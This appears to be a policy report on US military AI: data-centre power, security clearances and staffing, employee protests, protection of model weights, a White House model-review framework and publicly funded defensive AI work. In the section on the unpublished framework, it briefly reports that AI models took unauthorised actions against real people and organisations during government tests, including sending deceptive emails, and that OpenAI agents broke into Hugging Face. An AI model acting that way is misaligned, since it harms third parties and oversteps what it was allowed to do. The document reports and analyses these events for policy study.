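Large data centres can raise electricity bills if utilities spread the cost of new lines and power stations across all customers. The Trump administration responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the Department of Energy says will lower bills by adding more capacity than the data centres need. At Paducah, NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation for a 1.8-gigawatt campus. The spare 0.2 gigawatts could supply about 150,000 homes, but only when every generator is running. The site's 2.6 gigawatts of batteries can cover a brief shortfall but not a long breakdown. The pledge will protect other customers only if the contract makes the campus pay for new lines and for any backup power it takes from the grid.

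In an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey cited by Cook, about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) says officials are using federal land partly to overcome this opposition. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, in the left-wing magazine In These Times, objects that the government and technology companies are invoking "national security" to override the public.

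Supporters reply that the country needs data centres to compete with China and that the centres help local economies. The Department of Energy expects the Paducah project to create about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $167 million invested. A Kentucky congressman said state and local officials strongly supported the project. The site is a former uranium plant, which is less contentious than farmland. The security argument is most convincing when the armed forces will use the computing, and much weaker for an ordinary commercial campus on federal land.

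Critics also ask why taxpayers should help companies that would build anyway and don't need the money. SK Hynix, for example, is due to receive more than $450 million under the CHIPS Act. That is less than its average daily operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, when it made $62.1 billion.

Subsidies can still influence where memory makers expand. Without them, the Korean companies would probably build mostly in South Korea, and a factory there would be little use to the United States if a war closed the Pacific shipping routes. Memory makers also worry about building too much. SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-year, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. Subsidising a factory in Idaho can therefore provide security that the market wouldn't, whereas subsidising a data centre that a cloud company already plans to build in Virginia probably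 adds nothing.

The government can avoid some of this waste by asking for something specific in return. CNAS recommends attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure. Officials could also require developers to provide a share of their computing power in an emergency, as the Army is trying to do at Fort Bliss. Developers would accept such a condition more readily before construction, while they still need the land or the permit.

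## Recruiting, clearing and keeping the people

The armed forces can't use AI chips without people who can train a model, install it on a classified network and notice when it is wrong. These people can resign, and the law keeps many of the best out of classified work.

### Who the work depends on

Researchers train the general models, and most never work on a military project. Deployment engineers install the models on classified systems and build tools around them. Security staff protect the weights and the networks. Government officials have to choose among the products and test them, even as the procurement workforce shrinks.

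The United States had about 3.7 million people with security clearances at the end of fiscal 2023, about 1.26 million of them at Top Secret, according to *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, from the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net. That total covers every occupation, and there is no public count of the AI specialists in it. AI specialist groups are small; Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has around 1,000 staff tied to its London office.

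Government pay is far below what these companies offer. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. In ordinary defence contracting, a mid-career worker with a high-level clearance earns $30,000 to $45,000 more than one without, which is a strong incentive to get cleared at a typical contractor but a weak one for an AI researcher.

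Many of the researchers came from abroad. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, traced researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A foreign degree doesn't show someone's present citizenship, so these figures overstate how many could not get a clearance.

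### From sponsorship to a classified desk

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own; a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them for a job that requires access, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*. The company also needs its own clearance, which requires an agency or an already cleared contractor to confirm that a contract calls for one. A startup can therefore find that it needs a clearance to do the classified work that would qualify it for one.

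The applicant then fills in a long form on past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks records and conducts interviews. In the last stage, adjudication, officials weigh what the investigators found and decide whether the person is eligible. ClearanceJobs, another recruitment site, reported the average waits that DCSA gave contractors in 2026:

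| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Adjudication takes up more than half of the total at both levels, so hiring more investigators would not solve the problem.

Some official figures look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for Top Secret investigations and 40 for Secret ones, but those figures exclude the rest of the clearance process and the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that government-wide averages for the whole process also mix contractors with large numbers of military recruits. *What DCSA Actually Does*, also from ClearedJobs.Net, cites a December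 2025 GAO review that found 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate. A company planning to staff a classified project would do better to assume that clearances will take eight months rather than two.

The wait for a clearance could grow. DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, partly because automated checks on people who already have clearances were producing more alerts to resolve.

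Hiring someone who already has a clearance is much quicker, which helps explain the pay premium. The Council says that accepting a previously vetted person within the Pentagon takes up to two days. But an unresolved alert can stop an engineer from moving to a new contract, and ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have no reliable timetable for resolving one.

Even with a clearance, engineers can see only the information they need for their work, and the most sensitive programmes require separate approval. The work happens in a secure room, usually without phones or an ordinary internet connection, so AI engineers can't use most of the company computing and coding tools they are used to.

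### When the best people are foreign nationals

Only American citizens can hold a US security clearance. The government can give a non-citizen with a rare skill limited access, but not above Secret, and the same rule applies to green card holders. Naturalised citizens qualify for a clearance, although officials look closely at their relatives and property abroad. Permanent residents normally wait five years to become citizens, and applicants from India and China often wait years for permanent residence first.

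A company whose leading researchers are foreign nationals therefore has to divide its work. Uncleared staff can train the general model, improve its filters, and test it on invented data that resembles the military's. They can't see the mission, the real data or the request that made the model fail. If something goes wrong on a secret network, a cleared engineer has to describe the fault without revealing anything classified. Uncleared colleagues then try to reproduce and repair it, and the Pentagon tests the new version before installing it.

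This arrangement works fairly well while the military uses much the same model as everyone else, because most of the model's value comes from training that involves no secrets. It works badly when the Pentagon wants a model trained on classified data, because the company then needs cleared researchers as well as cleared engineers. The best person for a problem may be unable to help because they lack a clearance.

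Immigration rules affect how many such researchers reach the country. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on most new petitions for workers still abroad under the H-1B visa, the main route for skilled foreign workers. The order was to last a year unless renewed. Since February 2026, a separate rule has given higher-paid applicants better odds in the H-1B lottery.

Neither change does much direct harm to a frontier AI company. The charge is about 7 per cent of OpenAI's average yearly stock award and generally does not apply to foreign graduates already studying in the United States, and the new lottery favours employers that pay well. Universities and small firms have more to lose. They train many of the people whom the large companies later hire, so if fewer foreign students come, those companies could also be harmed after some years.

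### People who work on both sides

The quickest way to get scarce skills into a military unit is to borrow engineers from a company, as the Pentagon can do with OpenAI under the agreement that The Intercept obtained. The company pays their commercial salaries, and engineers who get stuck can ask the people who built the model. The drawback is that the military can come to depend on the company, a problem that Emil Michael had already blamed partly on Anthropic's embedded engineers. Engineers also have a conflict of interest when they help a commander decide what to build next, because their employer would sell it.

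The Army Reserve's Detachment 201 brings in executives instead. It has commissioned seven since June 2025, all as lieutenant colonels, including the technology chiefs of Palantir, Meta and Cloudflare and a former product chief of OpenAI. Members must serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely, according to Stan (2026), in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*. At that minimum, the whole unit provides:

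7 × 112 = 784 hours a year, or less than two-fifths of one full-time job.

The detachment can therefore supply advice but hardly any labour. The Army credits its first members with influencing work on munitions supply chains, industrial investment and counter-drone technology. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Alex Miller, the Army's technology chief, said these members had helped arrange for software developers to work with operational units and had adapted ideas from self-driving cars to aerial and maritime robots. The Army has published no evidence of whether this work made a difference.

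Critics objected from the start that the executives had a financial stake in companies that sell to the military. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) found almost no systematic oversight of such conflicts. The Army now says members must withdraw from any matter that affects their finances, disclose their holdings confidentially and take yearly ethics training. Lawyers review each task, and members can't take part in choosing suppliers.

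These rules are stricter than the 2025 criticism suggested, but they make the scheme less useful. Miller said that Shyam Sankar, a leading AI executive at Palantir, could not deal with AI programmes as an Army reservist and had helped with managing talent instead. Looser rules would let him give better advice, but that advice would be harder to trust. The Navy nevertheless wants a similar route into its own reserve (Harper, 2026, *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*).

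The US Tech Force is much larger and recruits people early in their careers for two years of full-time government work. It began in December 2025 with a goal of 1,000 people in its first group. Only 10 had started by May 2026 and about 60 by June, but the number reached about 500 in November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's information chief blamed slow onboarding. The government temporarily put another official on leave after he posted that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring harder. The Pentagon's own recruiting drive within the programme is called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

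The jump from 60 to 500 in five months suggests that the early delays were mostly administrative. It is less clear whether the recruits can do what the Pentagon most needs, because few people at the start of a career have the experience to judge a frontier model. The two-year term is also short for classified work. A recruit who waited as long as a contractor does for a Top Secret clearance would spend a third of the term waiting. The Council estimates that about 80 per cent of people undergoing vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, but this does not by itself give them access to classified information. Tech Force members are federal employees, so the criminal law on conflicts of interest bars them from taking part in official matters that affect their own finances.

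The Pentagon can also swap staff with companies through its Public-Private Talent Exchange, usually for three months to two years. A visiting company employee stays on the company's payroll and may not do work reserved for officials or see information that would give the employer a commercial advantage. Sending officials to AI companies may be the better use of the exchange. An official who had spent a year watching researchers test models would know what to ask of a supplier, and would bring that knowledge back to government.

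### Staff consent, from Project Maven to 2026

The Pentagon needs engineers who are willing to do defence work as well as cleared for it. In 2018, several Google employees resigned during a protest that led the company to leave Project Maven. After the protest, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It withdrew that pledge in February 2025.

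| Protest | Support | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | Thousands of Google staff | Leave the project | Google left |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", early 2026 | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff | Refuse mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | Both companies signed "lawful use" terms |
| Court brief, March 2026 | More than 30 OpenAI and Google staff | Lift Anthropic's designation | Courts divided |
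| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | About 600, later about 1,000 | Refuse classified work | Google signed |
| DeepMind union bid, May 2026 | 98% in a vote of one union's members | End use by the US and Israeli militaries | Google's work continued |

Unlike the Maven protest, the 2026 protests spread across rival companies. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported just over 450 signatures on the joint letter, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later counted nearly a thousand. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, signed the court brief (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). But the signers did not speak for their employers, as Irpan (2026) stressed in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department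 of War*.

Google did not give way this time, and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Its agreement states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. But legal experts quoted in Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, found no enforceable duty in that wording. OpenAI changed its contract language on surveillance in March after its staff protested, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much the staff influenced the change.

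Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March. Alex Turner, a research scientist, left DeepMind after Google signed, and a Google director left in June (Collins, 2026, *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"*). In October the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori quit DeepMind, according to a BBC report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under its AI principles and protects staff who raise concerns.

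None of these departures appears to have stopped or delayed any military work, but the known cases are probably an undercount. Liguori told the BBC that in principle her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. The known cases also leave out people who quietly change teams or never apply for a job.

Nolan's interviews suggest several reasons why protest has lost force since 2018. Layoffs have made staff easier to replace. Google closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organise. Its competitors had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had just punished the one company that refused.

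Maven was a separate project that an engineer could decline to join, but the Pentagon now buys the same general models that all the researchers help to improve. A company can therefore staff its classified projects with willing engineers and still lose researchers it depends on. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Liguori is an Italian living in London who first worked at DeepMind on routing electricity through power grids. She left because of American military work, though she could not have held an American clearance.

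DeepMind workers seeking to unionize are demanding an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body (Nolan (2026), *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The right to refuse would be easy to grant for deployment work, where a company would prefer volunteers anyway. It would do little for someone training Gemini, because no part of that work is purely civilian.

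Losing a few particular people might matter more than losing many. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten who were hard to replace, or perhaps Dean alone, could change its mind. Turner's plan was never really tested. Dean signed the brief, but Turner doubts that he pressed Google to reject the deal. When Dean left in the summer to found a startup, Google's chief executive held several meetings to try to keep him. No public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon, but Google's attempt to keep him supports Turner's view that a few people have bargaining power.

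### Whether AI eases the shortage

If models can do much of an engineer's work, as Claude increasingly does at Anthropic, companies need fewer engineers. The saving is greatest on classified systems, where each new person may take eight months to clear. An approved model can write tests, prompts and software on a secret network, supervised by one cleared engineer. But using AI to do engineers' work can increase dependence on a supplier even as it reduces the need for staff, as with the parts of Maven that Palantir had built using Claude Code.

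A model also can't take responsibility for a decision, so someone still has to judge whether the tests were good enough, approve the system and answer for it if it fails. Suppose a company needs 100 cleared engineers to maintain its military service, and AI tools cut that number to 20. Clearing 20 people is far easier, but if five resign, the company loses a quarter of the team instead of a twentieth, and new hires without clearances might not start for eight months.

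Automation affects protest in a similar way. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that shrinking headcounts had made it harder to organise the kind of opposition that ended Google's part in Maven. A petition matters less when the company needs fewer of the people who sign it, but the few specialists it still can't replace gain influence. AI probably eases the military's shortage of people who can write software, but leaves it more exposed to losing a few experts.

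A government could reduce that risk by clearing more people than a contract needs. But its own rules require contractors to request clearances only for staff who need access, and forbid them to build up a reserve. The Pentagon could write a few spare posts into its AI contracts, which would give companies a reason to sponsor extra engineers before anyone resigned.

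## Protecting AI companies from theft and sabotage

An engineer who can install and repair an AI model can often copy it too, as can an outsider who steals that engineer's login. FBI officials warn that China and other states are targeting American AI firms, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, and OpenAI has reported breaches aimed at details of its model designs.

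### What an attacker would want

A model's weights are usually the most valuable thing to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights pays none of that. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words at the time of the report, and a thief could run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The developer also can't get the copy back. RAND counts one, and arguably two, leading models that leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

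Stolen weights go out of date as the developer releases better models. Training methods can stay useful longer, since they help a rival build its own next model. In a later report, RAND considers these methods harder to protect than weights. Weights fill terabytes of storage, but an employee can give away an idea in conversation or leave it visible on a screen.

Spies would also want customer data, because the questions military staff ask a model could reveal their plans and worries. A saboteur would try to change the model, perhaps by planting misleading training data so that it fails on certain inputs. Unlike theft, a hidden change could make the military's own copy fail during a war, and the Pentagon's tests might miss it.

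### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
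|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Far fewer ways to reach the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Protections built into hardware, four layers |
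| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, eight layers |

The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, applied thoroughly. SL4 is much harder. One of its measures is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. If a model fills two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second (both figures are illustrative), copying it would take:

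2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

That would give the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought the measure would hardly affect legitimate users, but others thought it would be ineffective and severely disruptive.

At SL5, a company would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody could enter the storage area unsupervised. Engineers couldn't plug in an outside device, even to fix an urgent fault. Protection would have to match the government's standard for Top Secret information.

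RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. It expected some of the work to take years and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, but companies still have to implement it. Its requirements for data centres are meant to limit lost productivity. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Companies don't publish this information, so the estimate is hard to check.

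Nobody knows how much protection SL5 would provide. Some of RAND's experts believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Why a company would spend too little

AI companies have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights, but that reason doesn't include the harm a theft would do to everyone else. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a security measure costs $600 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the company $5 billion in lost business and the rest of the country $20 billion through misuse and lost military advantage.

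Benefit to the company: 0.05 × $5 billion = $250 million a year.

Benefit to the whole country: 0.05 × $25 billion = $1.25 billion a year.

The company would reject the measure, although it is worth about twice its cost to the country.

Slower research may deter companies from tightening security more than the expense does. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorised access to a model's weights to no more than a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A company that restricted access alone could fall behind its competitors. It could reduce the slowdown by giving researchers software that lets them run experiments on the weights but not copy them, and by applying the strictest rules only to its most capable models. A rule covering every leading American developer would prevent any of them from gaining an advantage by neglecting security. But it wouldn't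 slow the Chinese developers that publish their weights and so don't need to protect them from theft.

### What government can add

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that a few private companies face threats from foreign states that none of them can handle alone. They asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to set priorities for the field. Public-private security partnerships ranked sixth for importance but missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that reflects how hard a measure is to carry out and how much others are already doing. Easier measures ranked higher for cost-effectiveness. Specifications for red-team testing, in which experts attack a system as an adversary would, came second, and sharing information about threats and incidents came sixth.

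Only 14 people took part in the main workshop, so small differences in rank mean little. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-team testing and audits to AI companies and governments and could profit from the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. RAND's 2024 report also concluded that companies would need government help, but it shares some authors with the new paper, so its support is only partly independent.

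Intelligence may be the most useful thing a government can offer, because it may know from its own spying which foreign group is trying to break into a company, and how. A June 2026 executive order set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry partners (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Lawfare reports that Congress has also told the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on preventing theft and sabotage by foreign states. Companies need staff with security clearances to receive classified warnings, and those staff may be unable to share the warnings with the colleagues who would have to act on them.

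Governments can also vet company employees who handle model weights but do no classified work. The experts ranked such checks tenth for cost-effectiveness, although long queues and the number of foreign researchers would make them difficult. RAND wants red-team testing at SL4 to be done by people with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and a government could lend some of its own staff. It could also provide guarded sites that already meet the standard for Top Secret work.

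Public research funding would help with equipment that a single company has little reason to develop for its rivals. The experts gave high importance ratings to tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights and to confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. If public money paid for a working design, every developer could use it.

### Security rules in Pentagon contracts

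Congress took a first step towards binding rules in the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover weights, source code, training data and methods. Its strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's intelligence and weapons networks. The section applies to companies with "a contract or other agreement", which seems broad enough to include other transaction agreements.

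The advocacy group ARI lobbied for the section and argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it gives vendors a market incentive to build in security. That incentive is weak for the largest developers. Anthropic got about 1 per cent of its revenue from the Pentagon in early 2026, and a company in that position might give up the contract rather than rebuild its data centres. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, so the company could now fall outside the rules, even though its weights would be just as useful to a thief.

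The Pentagon has no deadline for finishing the framework. It owed Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted in July that the date had passed. A neighbouring section of the law required a wider review of the Pentagon's AI security by 31 August.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has suspended part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the scheme that the new rules are supposed to extend. Its second phase was due to begin on 10 November. The department announced the suspension and a 60-day review on 13 July, saying that costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Contractors must still protect military data and assess their own security. The scheme began with the defence act for fiscal 2020, and officials finalised it only in autumn 2025, according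 to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). If the AI rules take as long, they would be ready in about 2031.

The complaint about cost is fair for small suppliers. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites an official estimate that outside certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. For Smack Technologies, which has 19 employees, that would be about $31,000 per employee. Anthropic spends as much in four and a half minutes, at its third-quarter rate.

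But section 1513 directs the Pentagon to match its requirements to the work each company does. A small firm that builds an application on another developer's model may never hold that model's weights, so it wouldn't need the strictest protections. The burden on small firms therefore doesn't justify delaying rules for the few companies that train frontier models.

The act also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the Pentagon to favour speed, because Hegseth declared in his January strategy memo that "speed wins". They want Congress to check that officials take tampering and other risks seriously.

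### AI companies inside nuclear laboratories

The Department of Energy's national laboratories already have secure sites and long experience of guarding secrets. A 2025 law gave the department $150 million to develop AI models with industry through its laboratories. Los Alamos, which helps maintain the country's nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. CSIS expects such partnerships to help scientists find faults in the nuclear stockpile and detect cyberattacks, while the laboratories' data and simulations could improve the companies' models.

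Joint work between AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories also creates a larger target. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but joint AI work often takes place on less restricted ones. A spy looking for commercial secrets there might also find information related to nuclear weapons. American officials might then think the spy was scouting nuclear systems and retaliate more strongly than they would for ordinary espionage.

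CSIS suggests that this risk might deter some attackers. But it can deter only intruders who realise how close they are to nuclear systems, and the most dangerous misunderstandings are likely when intruders don't realise this.

Sharing data and models with more partners also gives attackers more places to steal them from. The administration plans an American Science Cloud that would share laboratory data with companies and universities, and an attacker could take the data from whichever partner protects it worst. Similarly, however well Los Alamos guards its copy of a model's weights, a thief can try to steal the developer's copy.

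CSIS recommends strictly checking the identity of science cloud users and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. A laboratory could also lower the risk by running a finished model on isolated machines with no connection to the company. This separation is harder when the laboratory and the company train new models together, because data and staff have to move between them.

### The White House's unpublished framework

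On 4 August 2026, White House staff showed AI companies a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Companies can choose to submit a model up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, models would stay in high-security storage with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

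These measures would make theft harder for about a month. A thief could still take the weights earlier, while the company was finishing and testing the model, or after release. The limits on employees could also slow research, since 30 days is a third of the time between releases if a company releases a new leading model every three months. But the limits might also prevent accidents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that critics have long seen companies' own use of unreleased models as a blind spot, and that one such model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

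The White House decided not to publish the framework and still had not by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that weren't briefed may stay out because they know too little about it. The framework excludes open models, so their developers avoid the review. But Nolan reports that companies working with open models are unsure whether they could submit one, and that some people think the exclusion could hurt them because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

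Secrecy could also hide safety problems. In the summer, the public learned from Britain's AI Security Institute that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, including sending deceptive emails. In September, the White House reportedly asked both companies to hold new models back from the British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). By November, officials had reportedly asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre to report informally to the White House, which raised doubts about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

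There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing a test of a model's hacking skills could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. A Semafor columnist says the government has little to hide yet, because methods for testing such models are at an early stage. Neither point justifies withholding which models the framework covers, what companies have agreed to do, or who gets early access. The government could publish those rules and a list of the models it has reviewed, while keeping the tests classified.

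## Paying for defensive AI work

An AI company that protects its own models keeps part of the benefit. Fixing a flaw in free software also protects competitors, hospitals and people who have never heard of the software. Much defensive AI work benefits others in this way, and it can go unfunded even when the companies whose models could do it have billions of dollars.

### Why useful protection goes unpaid

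Suppose a repair effort costs $10 million and saves each of 1,000 organisations $50,000:

1,000 × $50,000 = $50 million.

Suppose that repairing a piece of free software would cost $10 million and save each of the 1,000 organisations that use it $50,000. The total saving would be five times the cost, but an organisation that paid for the work alone would lose $9.95 million. If all 1,000 shared the bill, each would pay only $10,000. However, because the repaired software would be free, an organisation that paid nothing would get the same protection. Economists call such a benefit a public good. If fewer than 200 organisations agreed to contribute, each one's share would exceed the $50,000 it would save, and the scheme would fail.

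A very large user might save more than $10 million on its own, and so pay for the whole repair. A rich AI company makes the same calculation. It may contribute because it uses the software, wants good publicity or hopes to sell a similar service later, but being rich gives it no commercial reason to pay for everyone else's protection.

Demand for protection also peaks too late, just after a disaster. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes a "deep reluctance" to spend money on threats that may never appear. Officials who prevent a disaster have nothing to show for the money. A company that keeps specialists ready for an emergency may therefore have few customers until one happens.

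### Cyber defence: the AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and the federal health research agency ARPA-H ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis, describes it as the largest competition of its kind to date. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 42 teams entered the semifinal and seven reached the final, where their systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source software.

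The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code. Together, the seven systems found 54 (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A year earlier, the semifinalists had found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent. These are combined totals, so any single system may have done worse.

The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were in Java programs. The teams patched none of the six that were in C programs, although maintainers fixed one of those themselves. PHP and much other basic internet software is written in C.

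DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be proving a flaw existed, repairing it or assessing a report, so $152 is not the price of a complete repair. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final. By DARPA's count, prizes over the whole contest came to more than $29 million, about 80 times as much. Most of the public money therefore went into developing the systems. The teams agreed to release them as open-source software, so other defenders don't have to pay for that development again.

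DARPA then offered finalists another $1.4 million for using their systems on important real software, with limits of $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026. If DARPA paid out the whole sum, each flaw cost about $17,000, more than 100 times the cost of a contest task. Part of the difference is probably the labour of working with the people who maintain each project's code, which the contest mostly left out.

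### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model, to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it gave access to about 50 organisations responsible for important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

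Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, people had dealt with only a small part of what it found:

| Stage | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Six outside research firms did most of the checking, so the confirmed numbers are more reliable than the model's estimate. The reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request.

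Maintainers had repaired 14 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected more repairs soon, because many reports were recent, and thought it had missed some repairs that projects had not announced. But it also acknowledged a shortage of people. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them more time for repairs.

Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial tool, used a less powerful model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That count isn't fully comparable with the open-source one because it covers flaws of every severity. Still, the difference fits the public-good argument, since a company that repairs its own product gets most of the benefit, while open-source maintainers are often volunteers working for strangers.

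Anthropic estimated that its scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, or about four per project. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a project with four would need about two months if it handled them one at a time. Many projects could manage that, but money for repairs would do most good at projects with dozens of flaws and only one or two maintainers, which could not keep up.

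### The PHP repairs of October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70 per cent of websites. *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (Tom's Hardware) puts PHP's full-time staff at one. *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer* (Moren, 2026) describes another person many of these websites depend on.

In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that a tight budget limited the audit's scope. While fixing one of the problems the audit found, a developer noticed a fault in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody could show how to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking older websites or third-party extensions, and the team couldn't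 agree on one.

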